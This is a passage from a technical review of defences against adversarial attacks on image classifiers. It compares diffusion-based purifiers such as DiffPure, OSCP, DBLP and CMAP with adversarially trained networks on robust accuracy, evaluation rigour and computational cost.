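ADBM was trained only on l-infinity changes, but its robustness to l1 and l2 changes also improved. On the 100-class subset of ImageNet, it beat DiffPure by 0.5 to 4.3 points under four transferred attacks that aren't bounded by any of these norms, including one that changes an image's colours.

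The attack-trained FlowPure generalised badly, even when the attacker knew nothing about the purifier. The version trained on l-infinity PGD kept 16.40% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under a transferred l2 attack from AutoAttack, while DiffPure kept 89.25%. A version trained on the Carlini–Wagner attack, which searches for very small l2 changes, kept 51.84%.

The difference probably comes from the noise. ADBM still adds random noise to every input, which weakens small changes of any pattern, and its training adds to that protection. The attack-trained FlowPure relies entirely on recognising patterns like those in its training set.

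Training on attacks can also be slow. FlowPure's Carlini–Wagner version took 5.52 seconds per batch on an RTX 3090, or about 19 days for 300,000 batches. Collaert and colleagues generated the attacks during training for simplicity, but they could have prepared them in advance because the attacks depend only on the classifier. ADBM's attacks also depend on the purifier, so its developers have to keep generating new ones as the purifier changes.

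## Purification in a compressed latent space

Latent diffusion models denoise a compressed version of an image instead of its pixels, which reduces the computation needed for large photographs. OSCP and DBLP, two purifiers from 2025, build on Stable Diffusion, a public image generator of this kind. Their reported robust accuracies on ImageNet are above 74%, but these were measured against much weaker attacks than the ones that lowered DiffPure's score.

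### From pixels to latents and back

An encoder E turns the image x into a latent z = E(x), a small grid of numbers. For a 512×512 colour image, Stable Diffusion's latent is a 64×64 grid with four numbers at each position. That is 16,384 values instead of the image's 786,432, or 48 times fewer. The purifier adds noise to the latent as DiffPure does to pixels. A network then estimates the clean latent from the noisy one, and a decoder D turns that estimate into a full-size image for the classifier.

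The encoder and decoder each run once, regardless of the number of denoising steps. They add little to the running time of a 100-step purifier, but they may take as long as the denoising when there is only one step, because much of their work is at or near full resolution. A count of network evaluations leaves them out, so it understates the computation in a one-step latent purifier.

Lei and colleagues timed OSCP, their one-step latent purifier, against DiffPure at three image sizes. The middle column shows DiffPure's time divided by its 250 steps.

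| Image size | DiffPure, 250 steps | DiffPure, one step | OSCP, whole purification |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256×256 | 24 s | 0.10 s | 0.05 s |
| 512×512 | 70 s | 0.28 s | 0.1 s |
| 1024×1024 | 360 s | 1.44 s | 0.5 s |

At 512×512, OSCP is 700 times as fast as DiffPure. Taking one step instead of 250 accounts for a factor of 250, and working in latent space accounts for the remaining factor of 2.8. The latent has 1/48 as many values as the image, but the speedup from using it is much smaller than 48 because Stable Diffusion's denoiser is a large network and the encoder and decoder also take time.

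Purification takes about 0.1 seconds with OSCP and 11 seconds with DiffPure at 150 steps. Each DiffPure step therefore takes about 0.07 seconds. If DiffPure was timed at its usual 256×256 pixels, one-shot denoising in pixel space would be about as fast as OSCP. Compression matters more for larger images, where a single pixel-space step is slow.

### Detail lost in the encoding

Each position in the latent uses four numbers to represent the 192 color values in an 8×8 block of pixels. The decoder has to reconstruct the block's fine texture, and it gets some of it wrong even if the purifier adds no noise.

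The closest available measurement of this loss is OSCP's clean accuracy at 20 forward steps, where the noise leaves about 98% of the latent's variance in place. With a ResNet-50 classifier, it was 81.2% on a sample of 500 ImageNet images. The undefended classifier scored 80.55%, but on a larger set of 10,000 images. The sample seems to have been easier, since OSCP at 200 forward steps scored 79.2% on it and 77.63% on the larger set. If the same 1.6-point gap applies without a purifier, the undefended classifier would score about 82.1% on the sample. Encoding, light noise, one denoising pass and decoding would then lose about 1 point together, though this estimate is rough because the sample has only 500 images.

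The clean-accuracy loss is probably larger when the answer depends on small details. Lin and colleagues measured the effect of shrinking inputs to 256×256 in a pixel-space purifier, though they did not test latent purifiers. On photographs containing text, the loss was 35.7 points with shrinking and 4.0 points at the original resolution. Stable Diffusion's encoder also discards fine detail, and OSCP's training resized every image to 512×512, so small print is likely to become less legible.

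Compression also removes part of an attack, at least when the attacker has not planned for it. Under a PGD attack with a limit of 8/255, OSCP kept 43.4% accuracy at 20 forward steps, compared with 66.4% at 200. Twenty steps add little noise, so the encoder and decoder probably provided much of the protection at that setting.

That kind of protection tends to disappear once the attacker knows about it. Lin and colleagues tested defences on simulated web-shop pages with a much larger limit of 64/255. With JPEG compression, accuracy was 40.0% against an attacker who did not know about the defence and 8.3% against one who did. With a diffusion purifier using four evaluations, accuracy fell from 87.5% to 57.5% when the attacker knew about the defence.

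The encoder also gives an adaptive attacker a new target. *Towards Robust Defense against Customization via Protective Perturbation Resistant to Diffusion-based Purification* (2025) identifies it as the vulnerable part of latent diffusion models. PGD became much less effective when it could not use the encoder's gradients. *Latent Transfer Attack* (2026) uses Stable Diffusion's encoder and decoder to search for a latent whose decoded image fools a classifier, which limits the attack to changes the decoder can produce. Encoding and decoding such an image again would probably remove less of the attack than it would with ordinary PGD.

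### How OSCP trains and purifies

OSCP combines training on attacks with a consistency model, which denoises in one pass. Lei and colleagues distilled the model from Stable Diffusion v1.5 using LoRA, which trains only a small set of added weights and so takes much less computation than retraining the whole network.

For each training image, ten steps of PGD search for a change δ to the latent that makes a ResNet-50 misclassify the decoded image. The network then trains on

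z_t = √α · z + √(1 − α) · (ε + δ)

where z is the clean latent and ε is Gaussian noise. At low noise levels, α is close to 1 and the attack disappears along with the noise, so the path ends at a clean latent. If the attack kept its full strength throughout, the path would end at an attacked latent, and a consistency model returns whatever lies at the end of its path. A second, lightly weighted penalty directly measures the distance between the network's output and the clean latent.

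The training images do not quite match the images the purifier receives in use. An attacked image already contains the change δ when noise is added, so the noised latent contains √α · δ, whereas in training it contains √(1 − α) · δ. At OSCP's usual 200 forward steps, Stable Diffusion's standard schedule gives weights of about 0.87 and 0.50, so a change of the same size is about 1.8 times as strong in use as in training.

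Training took 20,000 updates with four images each, on 40,000 images from ImageNet's validation set. Lei and colleagues kept the other 10,000 for testing.

At prediction time, OSCP also extracts an edge map from the image with the Canny detector, a fixed procedure that marks sharp changes in brightness. An add-on network called ControlNet feeds this map to the denoiser, which can then restore outlines hidden by the noise. The edge map carries much less of the input than the guidance in GDMP, which pulled the whole image back towards the attacked version. Changing brightness by a few levels often leaves the edges in place, but an attacker could try to add or erase faint edges.

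The detector has no weights to attack, and its hard thresholds block ordinary gradients, so a tester needs an approximation such as BPDA to attack through it.

Lei and colleagues tested the two parts separately on 500 images with a ResNet-50. The attack was PGD with 100 steps and a limit of 4/255.

| Edge map | Training on attacks | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 75.0% | 72.4% |
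| No | Yes | 74.0% | 72.6% |
| Yes | No | 77.0% | 73.2% |
| Yes | Yes | 76.8% | 75.0% |

The edge map raises clean accuracy by 2 to 3 points. Training on attacks does not raise clean accuracy. It adds 1.8 points of robust accuracy with the edge map but only 0.2 without it. These differences are small for a sample of 500 images. A standard latent consistency model with neither addition comes within 2.6 points of the full system under this attack.

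OSCP also drops a term in the consistency model that copies part of the noisy latent straight to the output, because the copied part could carry the attack through. Removing the term raised robust accuracy at three of five noise levels and lowered it at the other two, by about 1 point or less each time, so it probably makes no real difference.

On the 10,000 test images, OSCP reduced clean accuracy by 2.9 points, from 80.55% without a defense to 77.63%. DiffPure reduced it by 4.8 points in the same comparison. With a ResNet-152, OSCP reduced it by 2.5 points. On the smaller sample, the losses were 3.4 points with a vision transformer, 4.4 with a Swin transformer and 5.0 with a wide ResNet.

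### The attack behind the 74.19%

OSCP's main result is 74.19% robust accuracy under AutoAttack at the 4/255 limit. The same table gives DiffPure 73.02%, which is consistent only with a transferred attack. In their original tests with a ResNet-50 and the same limit, Nie and colleagues measured 67.01% for DiffPure under transferred attacks and 40.93% under their adaptive attack.

Lei and colleagues' definition of the attack supports the same interpretation. The attack maximises the error of the classifier C on the changed image x + δ, and the formula does not include the purifier.

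The reported running times also suggest that the attack did not run the purifier at each of its 100 steps. The evaluation took 3 hours, compared with 48 hours for GDMP. GDMP needs about 9 seconds per image, so purifying 10,000 images twice, once clean and once attacked, would take 50 hours, which leaves no time for such an attack. Processing images in batches could save some time, but hardly enough to change the conclusion.

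The 74.19% is therefore OSCP's accuracy against an attacker who doesn't know about the purifier. Even against this attacker, OSCP leads DiffPure by only 1.17 points, about as much as chance could produce between two scores on 10,000 images. The lead also comes from OSCP's higher clean accuracy, since the attack lowered OSCP's accuracy by 3.4 points and DiffPure's by 2.8.

Another of OSCP's results shows that this attack is a weak test. With the perturbation limit doubled to 8/255, accuracy under AutoAttack was 74.3% on 1,000 images. An attack that works against the whole system should do clearly more damage when the limit is doubled. PGD at 8/255 left 66.4% accuracy on the 500-image sample, so AutoAttack was the weaker of the two transferred attacks.

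### The adaptive test

Lei and colleagues also ran Diff-PGD, an attack that uses a diffusion model while searching for the adversarial image, with ten steps and a perturbation limit of 8/255. *DBLP* repeats their figures and adds its own.

| Classifier | DiffPure | OSCP | DBLP |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 53.8% | 59.0% | 63.0% |
| ResNet-152 | 49.4% | 56.5% | 59.4% |
| WideResNet-50-2 | 52.2% | 57.9% | 60.7% |
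| ConvNeXt-B | 42.9% | 49.1% | 52.4% |
| Swin-B | 45.1% | 53.9% | 58.3% |
| ViT-B-16 | 16.6% | 34.1% | 38.2% |

OSCP outperforms DiffPure with every classifier, and by 17.5 points with the vision transformer in the last row. But OSCP used 250 forward steps, more than in its main tests, while DiffPure used 100, fewer than its usual 150 for ImageNet. The extra noise may therefore explain part of OSCP's lead, and it also lowers OSCP's clean accuracy somewhat.

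Lei and colleagues also do not say whether the attack's gradients pass through OSCP's encoder, denoiser and edge map. If they pass through an ordinary pixel-space diffusion model instead, the attack is close to adaptive against DiffPure but closer to a transfer attack against OSCP.

In either case, the attack was weak. It left DiffPure with 53.8% accuracy on a ResNet-50 at 8/255, whereas earlier attacks had reduced DiffPure's accuracy to between 28% and 41% at 4/255. A full-gradient attack with 200 steps would probably reduce OSCP's accuracy far below the reported 59.0%.

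Lei and colleagues argue that OSCP does not need to be tested with expectation over transformation (EOT), because its consistency model is deterministic. But OSCP adds fresh Gaussian noise to the latent before denoising, so two runs on the same image can give different results. DiffPure with a deterministic sampler has the same kind of random input, and averaging over runs greatly strengthened Liu and colleagues' attack on it.

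The experiments used a fixed random seed. If the attacker and the defender drew exactly the same noise, averaging could be unnecessary, and the test would measure robustness to an attacker who knows the noise. Hoang and colleagues list a robust accuracy of only 4.98% for a deterministic diffusion purifier on CIFAR-10 under such an attack, so a score of 59.0% would be surprising unless the gradients were poor. If the draws differed, the attack needed averaging but did not use it.

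*MANI-Pure* independently tested OSCP on ImageNet with a different classifier, CLIP ViT-L/14, and attacks it describes as adaptive, including PGD with EOT. OSCP's accuracy was between 65.7% and 71.6% with or without an attack. With the same classifier on CIFAR-10, DiffPure's accuracy under attack was always within 2 points of its clean accuracy of 86.52%. But full-gradient attacks cut DiffPure's CIFAR-10 accuracy roughly in half, so the attacks in this comparison probably missed most of the weakness in both purifiers.

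### DBLP

DBLP starts from the same version of Stable Diffusion as OSCP, uses the same LoRA technique and also trains for 20,000 updates. It differs in how it adds the attack to the training images and how its purifier computes edges.

Its training latents are

z_t = √α_t · z + √(1 − α_t) · ε + w_t · δ

w_t = α_T · (1 − α_t) / (√α_t · (1 − α_T))

where T is the noisiest point of the path. This is ADBM's formula, moved from pixels to latents. The weight w_t is chosen so that the attack cancels out of the equations for the return path, which lets the purifier follow that path without knowing δ. At the clean end the weight is zero, and at T it equals √α_T, the weight an attack really has after noising.

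The formula's effect depends on what T means. In ADBM, T is the purifier's own noise level. If T is 200 forward steps in DBLP, the attack's weight at that step is 0.87, the same as during purification, which would correct the mismatch in OSCP's training. But DBLP's algorithm draws noise levels from the whole schedule, which suggests that T is the end of that schedule. α_T is then only about 0.005, so the weight at 200 forward steps is about 0.001. The training inputs would then contain almost no attack at the noise levels where purification takes place.

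Under 100-step PGD at 4/255, this training gave 75.6% robust accuracy, compared with 73.5% for ordinary consistency distillation. If the second reading of T is right, the 2.1-point gain probably comes from something else, such as the penalty for distance from the clean latent, or from chance.

*DBLP* criticises OSCP's edge detector for using the same thresholds on every image and for picking up noise from the attack. DBLP instead blurs the image by several different amounts, extracts edges from each version with thresholds fitted to that image, and blends the maps, giving more weight to those that match the brightness changes in the input. Robust accuracy was 74.2% without edges, 74.8% with one edge map and 75.6% with the blend. Image quality improved more clearly, with a typical pixel error of about 13 levels out of 255 for DBLP and 16 for both OSCP and DiffPure.

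With a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, DBLP's clean accuracy was 78.2%, a loss of 2.4 points. Its robust accuracy was 74.8% under AutoAttack at 4/255 and 74.2% under a 200-step PGD attack at 8/255. As with OSCP, doubling the perturbation limit barely lowered robust accuracy, so these attacks were probably transferred too.

The comparison table in *DBLP* lists DiffPure at 42.88% and OSCP at 73.89%, both under 100-step PGD with a ResNet-50. Lei and colleagues measured a difference of only about 1 point between the two purifiers. The table's gap is 31 points because its DiffPure score comes from a much stronger test.

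In the DBLP paper, DBLP takes about 0.2 seconds per image, while OSCP takes 0.8 seconds and DiffPure takes 53 seconds on the same task. Lei and colleagues reported 0.1 seconds for OSCP and 11 seconds for DiffPure, so the two papers' timings can't be compared directly. DBLP and OSCP each run Stable Diffusion's denoiser once, so the fourfold difference between them is hard to explain by method alone. DBLP's new solver saves only about 0.04 seconds.

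### Searching for a latent code

A purifier can also search for a latent that generates a picture close to the input, without using an encoder. In *Adversarial Purification by Consistency-aware Latent Space Optimization on Data Manifolds*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2024) propose CMAP, which does this with a consistency model. CMAP relies on the model having learned to generate ordinary images, so that it reproduces the object more readily than the adversarial perturbation.

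The consistency model works on pixels, and "latent" here means the random noise from which it generates an image. For a CIFAR-10 image, that noise has 3,072 values, as many as the image itself, so the latent is not compressed.

CMAP starts from K random noise vectors and generates a picture from each. It then adjusts the vectors to bring the pictures closer to the input, as measured by pixel differences and structural similarity. A penalty keeps the average and spread of the vectors close to those of ordinary Gaussian noise. The classifier then labels all K pictures, and a vote among the labels decides the prediction.

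The penalty is needed because a long enough search starts to reproduce the attack as well. Without it, robust accuracy rose at first and then fell as the search continued. On CIFAR-10, raising the penalty's weight fivefold lowered clean accuracy from 91.53% to 88.73% but raised robust accuracy under PGD with EOT from 65.07% to 74.60%.

On CIFAR-10, the search adjusts each of ten vectors 200 times. That takes 2,000 forward and 2,000 backward passes per image, plus ten forward passes for the final pictures. On a 100-class subset of ImageNet shrunk to 64×64 pixels, it adjusts each of five vectors 300 times, which takes 1,500 passes in each direction. The vectors can run in parallel, but the adjustments to each one have to happen in order. A consistency model generates each picture quickly, but the search needs so many that CMAP is slower than DiffPure, the method it was meant to improve on.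 A CIFAR-10 image took 35.39 seconds with CMAP and 7.44 seconds with DiffPure on the same hardware.

CMAP's robust accuracy of 74.60% at the 8/255 limit is 26 points above DiffPure's in the same test, but the attack computed gradients by replacing the search with a shorter process that adds noise to the image and denoises it. Under AutoAttack, CMAP's accuracy rose from 78.67% at 8/255 to 80.73% at the looser 16/255 limit, so the gradients were probably misleading.

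Zhang and colleagues also designed an attack for CMAP. It searches for noise vectors whose generated images look like the original but fool the classifier, then trims the result to fit the pixel limit. This lowered accuracy to 68% on CIFAR-10 and 47% on the ImageNet subset. PGD with EOT was stronger on the ImageNet subset, where it lowered accuracy to 39.87%. The CMAP attack also does not account for how changing the input would alter the defender's own search. Doing so would require passing gradients through the search's 200 or 300 adjustments, each of which already includes a gradient calculation.

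The method also works with a compressed latent. Replacing the consistency model with the encoder-decoder from DiT, an image generator, raised clean accuracy on the ImageNet subset from 61.93% to 68.20% and robust accuracy from 39.87% to 43.60%. On CIFAR-10, a similar network raised clean accuracy to 92.80% but lowered robust accuracy to 58.80%. The robust accuracy figures may not be comparable, since at least some of the tests with other generators used attacks on the classifier alone.

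The purifier in *Universal Adversarial Purification with DDIM Metric Loss for Stable Diffusion* encodes the image, adjusts the latent until it passes the reconstruction test, and decodes the result. It protects an image generator, so using it with a classifier would require a separate test of how many images are still labeled correctly after purification.

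## Comparison with adversarially trained classifiers

Adversarially trained classifiers are now clearly more robust than diffusion purifiers to l-infinity attacks, the kind used to train these classifiers, and need only one forward pass per prediction. Purifiers are much more robust to kinds of attack that were not used in the classifier's training. They can also protect a model that would take too much compute to retrain.

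Li and colleagues compared the two defences on the same datasets, with the attack best suited to each. They used AutoAttack on the adversarially trained classifiers, which are deterministic, and full-gradient PGD with EOT on the purifiers, which are random. AutoAttack would have overestimated the purifiers' robustness. DiffPure's accuracy was 53.9% at the l1 limit and 63.9% at the l2 limit under AutoAttack, but 44.3% and 60.8% under PGD with EOT.

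The table gives their CIFAR-10 results with WideResNet-70-16. The limits are 8/255 for l-infinity, 12 for l1 and 1 for l2.

| System | Clean | Robust, l-infinity | Robust, l1 | Robust, l2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary classifier, no defence | 97.02% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Adversarially trained (Gowal and colleagues, 2020) | 91.10% | 65.92% | 8.26% | 27.56% |
| Adversarially trained (Wang and colleagues, 2023) | 93.25% | 70.72% | 8.48% | 28.98% |
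| DiffPure, five steps | 92.5% | 42.2% | 44.3% | 60.8% |
| ADBM, five steps | 91.9% | 47.7% | 49.6% | 63.3% |

Adversarial training also reduces clean accuracy. On CIFAR-10, Wang and colleagues' adversarially trained network loses 3.8 points compared with the ordinary classifier, while DiffPure loses 4.5 and ADBM 5.1. The defences therefore differ little in clean accuracy, but under l-infinity attacks Wang and colleagues' network is 23 points more accurate than ADBM and 28.5 points more accurate than DiffPure.

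The pattern is the same on the other datasets. The table compares ADBM with the adversarially trained classifier with the highest l-infinity score on each dataset. The l-infinity limit is 8/255 for SVHN and 4/255 for the other two. The l1 and l2 limits are 75 and 2 on ImageNet-100, the 100-class subset of ImageNet, whose images have far more pixels.

| Dataset | System | Clean | Robust, l-infinity | Robust, l1 | Robust, l2 |
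|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | Adversarially trained | 95.56% | 64.00% | 0.14% | 5.07% |
| SVHN | ADBM | 93.5% | 47.9% | 51.2% | 65.7% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | Adversarially trained | 57.59% | 38.41% | 10.73% | 27.21% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | ADBM | 59.6% | 29.3% | 46.0% | 38.1% |
| ImageNet-100 | Adversarially trained | 79.5% | 50.3% | 3.9% | 23.8% |
| ImageNet-100 | ADBM | 79.5% | 25.2% | 58.6% | 61.3% |

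On Tiny-ImageNet, adversarial training lowers clean accuracy by 11.9 points from an undefended 69.49%, while ADBM lowers it by 9.9. Purification therefore doesn't always lose more clean accuracy than adversarial training. The ImageNet-100 comparison is slightly uneven because the adversarially trained networks had learned all 1,000 ImageNet classes, and Li and colleagues removed the 900 unneeded outputs.

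### Why DiffPure's lead disappeared

In 2022, Nie and colleagues reported that DiffPure beat adversarial training on both clean and robust accuracy. With WideResNet-70-16 on CIFAR-10, DiffPure had 90.07% clean accuracy and 71.29% robust accuracy. The best adversarially trained network that used no extra real photographs in training had 88.74% and 66.60%. Both robust accuracies were measured with AutoAttack at 8/255, but the attack on DiffPure also used EOT and adjoint gradients.

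Better attacks have since cut DiffPure's measured robust accuracy to 45.83%, while the best adversarially trained classifier has reached 73.71%. DiffPure has therefore gone from leading by 4.7 points to trailing by 27.9. Of that 32.6-point swing, 25.5 points come from evaluating DiffPure properly and 7.1 from progress in adversarial training. With the new measurement, DiffPure would have trailed even the classifiers of 2022.

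The clean-accuracy lead disappeared because adversarial training improved. Much of the improvement came from training on images generated by diffusion models, the same type of model that DiffPure uses. Wang and colleagues used 50 million generated images.

The ImageNet claim has not held up either. With a ResNet-50 at 4/255, Nie and colleagues measured 40.93% robust accuracy for DiffPure and 37.89% for the best adversarially trained network. Later attacks on DiffPure with the same classifier design, although limited by computing time, found robust accuracies of 38.71% and 28.13%.

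Nie and colleagues also combined the two defences by passing purified images to an adversarially trained classifier. This raised robust accuracy under AutoAttack, but the attack again used gradients from the adjoint method, so it is unclear whether the combination would help against a full-gradient attack.

### RobustBench's leaders and rules

RobustBench, a public leaderboard for robust classifiers, ranks models by their lowest robust accuracy under any accepted attack. The table shows selected CIFAR-10 entries at the 8/255 limit as of April 2026, starting with the leader.

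| Network | Clean | Robust | Generated training images |
|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-94-16 (2024) | 93.68% | 73.71% | 300 million |
| WideResNet-82-8 (2024) | 93.11% | 71.59% | 300 million |
| WideResNet-70-16 (2023) | 93.25% | 70.69% | 50 million |
| ResNet-152 with WideResNet-70-16 (2024) | 95.19% | 69.71% | 50 million |
| WideResNet-28-10 (2023) | 92.44% | 67.31% | 20 million |
| PreActResNet-18 (2021) | 87.35% | 58.50% | 100 million |
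| WideResNet-34-10 (2018) | 87.14% | 44.04% | None |

DiffPure's 45.83% is close to the score of the 2018 network, from the paper that popularized adversarial training. DiffPure has higher clean accuracy than that network, but the combined system in the fourth row does better than DiffPure on both measures. It mixes the outputs of an accurate network and a robust one, which recovers some of the clean accuracy lost in adversarial training.

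The scores of ordinary adversarially trained networks have also been stable. Where RobustBench lists an additional attack on such a network, the resulting score is at most 0.13 points below AutoAttack's. The large corrections affect networks with unusual components. For example, one with a layer based on differential equations fell from 71.28% to 64.20%, below the 66.56% of the network it was built on. DiffPure's drop of more than 25 points is therefore typical of defences that interfere with gradients, not of plain adversarial training.

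In *RobustBench*, Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues only accept defences that generally have non-zero gradients with respect to their input, always give the same output for the same input, and don't run an optimisation loop. They set these rules because defences that break them often make gradient-based attacks harder without making the model much more robust. They make an exception for defences with provable guarantees, such as randomized smoothing.

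DiffPure breaks the second rule because it draws fresh noise for each input, so its absence from the leaderboard is not evidence about its robustness. A developer could meet the rule by fixing the noise in advance, but an attacker who knew the noise would defeat most of the protection, as happened in Liu and colleagues' tests.

For ImageNet, *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (2024) attributes earlier progress partly to larger networks and presents AdvXL, a method for training giant models on web-scale data. It reports new records under AutoAttack with the very large vision transformer ViT-g and the DataComp-1B dataset. Adversarial training is therefore no longer limited to small images and medium-sized networks, although such a model is far beyond what most defenders could train.

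### Attacks that training did not cover

On CIFAR-10, an l2 change of length 1 is shorter than a full-strength l-infinity change, which has length 1.74, but Wang and colleagues' network scores only 28.98% against the l2 change. The attacker can put the whole l2 change into 100 of the 3,072 pixel values and move each by about 25 levels, which is more than the l-infinity training ever included. If the attacker spread the same change evenly over all the values, each would move by less than 5 levels, which the network was trained to withstand.

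DiffPure adds equal noise in every direction, so the length of an adversarial change matters more than its shape. The length of the l2 change is about six times the noise's standard deviation, and that of the full l-infinity change about ten times, which fits DiffPure's higher accuracy under the l2 attack.

An attacker who can choose among the three kinds of change will use the one that works best, which limits Wang and colleagues' network to at most 8.48% accuracy and ADBM to at most 47.7%. More l-infinity training doesn't seem to help. Between the 2020 and 2023 networks in the first table, l-infinity robustness rose by 4.8 points, but l1 robustness by only 0.2 and l2 robustness by 1.4.

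The purifier's advantage shrinks if the defender trains the classifier against the right attack. At an l2 limit of 0.5, Croce and colleagues list 95.54% clean accuracy and 84.97% robust accuracy for a WideResNet-70-16 trained against l2 attacks. Lee and Kim measured 79.45% robust accuracy for DiffPure at the same limit under PGD with EOT, though with a smaller classifier. Purification is therefore useful mainly because the defender doesn't have to guess the attack.

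Training methods that aim to cover unforeseen attacks have been less successful so far. Nie and colleagues cite one that trains against changes people would find hard to see. With a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10, it had a clean accuracy of 82.4% and scored 30.2% under l-infinity attacks, 34.9% under l2 attacks of length 1 and 46.4% under StAdv, which bends the image. DiffPure scored 55.0% under StAdv, but that test used the unreliable adjoint gradients, so its lead of about 9 points could easily disappear in a better test.

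The design of the network also affects how well training carries over to new attacks. In *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet* (2023), Singh, Croce and Hein developed a training scheme for several modern architectures. For example, they replaced the first layer of a vision transformer, which cuts the image into patches, with a short stack of convolution layers. They found that such changes improved robustness to l-infinity attacks, and to l1 and l2 attacks even more, although they had trained the networks only on l-infinity attacks.

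Purifiers also did better against attackers who could see only a system's outputs. Li and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 at the 8/255 limit with the Square attack, which tries random changes and keeps the ones that work. ADBM kept 91.50% accuracy, compared with 76.30% for Wang and colleagues' adversarially trained network. The network's score is close to its worst-case accuracy, while ADBM's is 44 points above its own. Part of the difference probably comes from the randomness in ADBM's outputs, which makes it hard for the attacker to tell whether a small change helped. An attacker could submit each image several times and average the results, but this would take many more queries.

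On ImageNet-100, Li and colleagues tested attacks that aren't bound by the usual limits. The purifier ADBM scored 42.7% against an attack that concentrates its changes in patches, while the better of two adversarially trained networks scored 29.4%. Against Diff-PGD, a diffusion-based attack, the scores were 72.4% and 49.8%. The attackers did not know about the purifier, so these results favour purification only where that knowledge is hard to obtain.

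### Nine other test-time defences

DiffPure belongs to a family of defences that do extra computation on each input. *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses* (Croce, Gowal and colleagues, 2022) retested nine of these defences on CIFAR-10, but not DiffPure. It compared each defence's inference time and robust accuracy with those of its underlying classifier alone.

The attacks differ between rows because Croce and colleagues adapted them to each defence. Most use APGD, a version of PGD with an adaptive step size, with BPDA or EOT added where needed. The perturbation limit is 8/255 except for the sixth defence, where it is 2/255.

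| What the defence does at prediction time | Time, relative to classifier | Earlier score | Retested score | Classifier alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passes features through a stabilising layer | 2× | 57.76% | 52.2% | 53.9% |
| Adjusts the input in one learned step | 4× | 65.07% | 12.6% | 7.7% |
| Raises the classifier's confidence in its first answer | 8× | 79.2% | 66.6% | 66.6% |
| Makes the input look less attacked to a detector | 40× | 52.65% | 43.8% | 49.3% |
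| Shifts the input to raise the error summed over all classes | 46× | 65.70% | 61.0% | 63.0% |
| Corrects the network's internal activations | 59× | 34.5% | 5.6% | 0.0% |
| Adds noise and removes it with a score network | 176× | 69.71% | 33.7% | 0.0% |
| Adjusts the input using comparisons with other images | 407× | 63.83% | 58.4% | 59.4% |
| Adjusts the input until altered copies get similar answers | 518× | 51.02% | 3.7% | 0.0% |

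Every score fell, and four fell by more than half. Slower defences were not consistently more robust, and the slowest kept only 3.7%. Four of the defences made an already robust classifier slightly worse.

The noise-and-score method in the seventh row is the most similar to DiffPure, and it gained the most over its classifier. It makes ten noisy copies of each image and cleans each copy in ten steps, with two network evaluations per step, for a total of 200 evaluations per image. Its original test used BPDA, while Croce and colleagues computed the real gradients and averaged them over 200 runs. Lee and Kim later measured 33.48% for the same method, almost exactly the retested score.

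The results for robust classifiers are a reason for caution about combining DiffPure with adversarial training. In their original tests, several of these defences also seemed to add a few points to a robust network, but the gain disappeared under a suitable attack. One cause was a default setting in AutoAttack, which returns the unchanged image when its attack fails. Attacks on a robust classifier fail for most images, so a tester who transfers AutoAttack's output to the full defence is mostly testing it on clean images. For the defence in the first row, this test gave 60.9% accuracy, while transferring the failed attempts as well gave 52.2%.

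Croce and colleagues still consider test-time defences promising but question whether the slowest ones are practical. DiffPure, which slows inference by a factor of roughly 190 to 500, is among the slowest.

### Training once or paying for every query

Purification adds computation to every prediction, while adversarial training adds it only during training. Which method requires less computation over a system's lifetime therefore depends on how many images the system will classify.

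The computation needed for adversarial training can be roughly estimated in denoiser evaluations. By Li and colleagues' timings, an evaluation takes 0.044 seconds on an RTX 3090 and a forward pass of WideResNet-70-16 takes about 0.016 seconds, or 0.36 evaluations. If the developer attacks every training image with ten PGD steps, a common choice, each image needs 11 forward and 11 backward passes, including the final update. If a backward pass takes twice as long as a forward pass, these take as long as 33 forward passes, or about 12 denoiser evaluations.

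The number of queries at which the two defences have used equal amounts of computation is

Q = N × (12 × E + g) / K

where N is the number of training images, E is how many times training goes through them, g is the number of evaluations needed to generate each image, and K is the number of purification steps per query. The table assumes g = 35 for generated images, which is typical of a fast CIFAR-10 sampler.

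| Adversarial training | Total in denoiser evaluations | Break-even with 100 steps | Break-even with one step |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10's own 50,000 images, 200 passes | 120 million | 1.2 million queries | 120 million queries |
| 50 million generated images, already available, one pass | 600 million | 6 million | 600 million |
| 50 million images generated first, one pass | 2.35 billion | 23.5 million | 2.35 billion |
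| 50 million images generated first, ten passes | 7.75 billion | 77.5 million | 7.75 billion |

A service that classifies a million images a day would reach the third row's break-even point after 24 days with 100-step purification, but after more than six years with one-step purification. Reducing the number of steps therefore changes which defence uses less computation for many realistic systems.

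These numbers are accurate only to within a factor of a few. The timings are for single images, and large training batches could change the ratio between the two networks' times. If a classifier pass took as long as a denoiser evaluation, the third row's total would rise from 2.35 to 3.4 billion. The number of training passes matters more. The current RobustBench leader used 300 million generated images, which would raise the break-even point at least sixfold for the same number of passes.

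The first row needs the least training, but a WideResNet-70-16 trained without additional images reaches only 85.29% clean accuracy and 57.14% robust accuracy on RobustBench. This classifier is already more robust than ADBM against l-infinity attacks. The generated images are needed mainly to raise clean accuracy to the purifier's level and to increase robustness further.

The estimate excludes the diffusion model's training because generating images and purifying them both require a trained diffusion model. ADBM's fine-tuning uses 128 images per step and, counted the same way, adds only about 60 million denoiser evaluations, or 2.5% of the third row's total.

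### A larger classifier for the same inference time

A defender who has time for purification at prediction could instead run a larger adversarially trained network. One-step purification with WideResNet-70-16 takes 0.060 seconds on the RTX 3090. The leading adversarially trained network, WideResNet-94-16, should take about 0.022 seconds, because it is as wide as WideResNet-70-16 and has about a third more layers. Its robust accuracy at 8/255 is 73.71%, compared with 43.0% for one-step DiffPure and 45.7% for one-step ADBM.

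The two options also need similar amounts of memory. The purifier and its classifier together have 371 million parameters. If parameters grow in proportion to depth, WideResNet-94-16 has about 360 million.

The purifier's time budget would allow a network almost three times as slow as WideResNet-94-16. RobustBench results give a rough idea of what such a network might gain. The arithmetic in a WideResNet grows roughly with its depth and the square of its width, so WideResNet-94-16 does about 4.6 times as much work as WideResNet-82-8. It scores 2.1 points higher after training on the same number of generated images. An older pair of networks gained 2.7 points from seven times as much work. If the trend continued, using the whole budget would add about 1.4 points and bring robust accuracy to roughly 75%.

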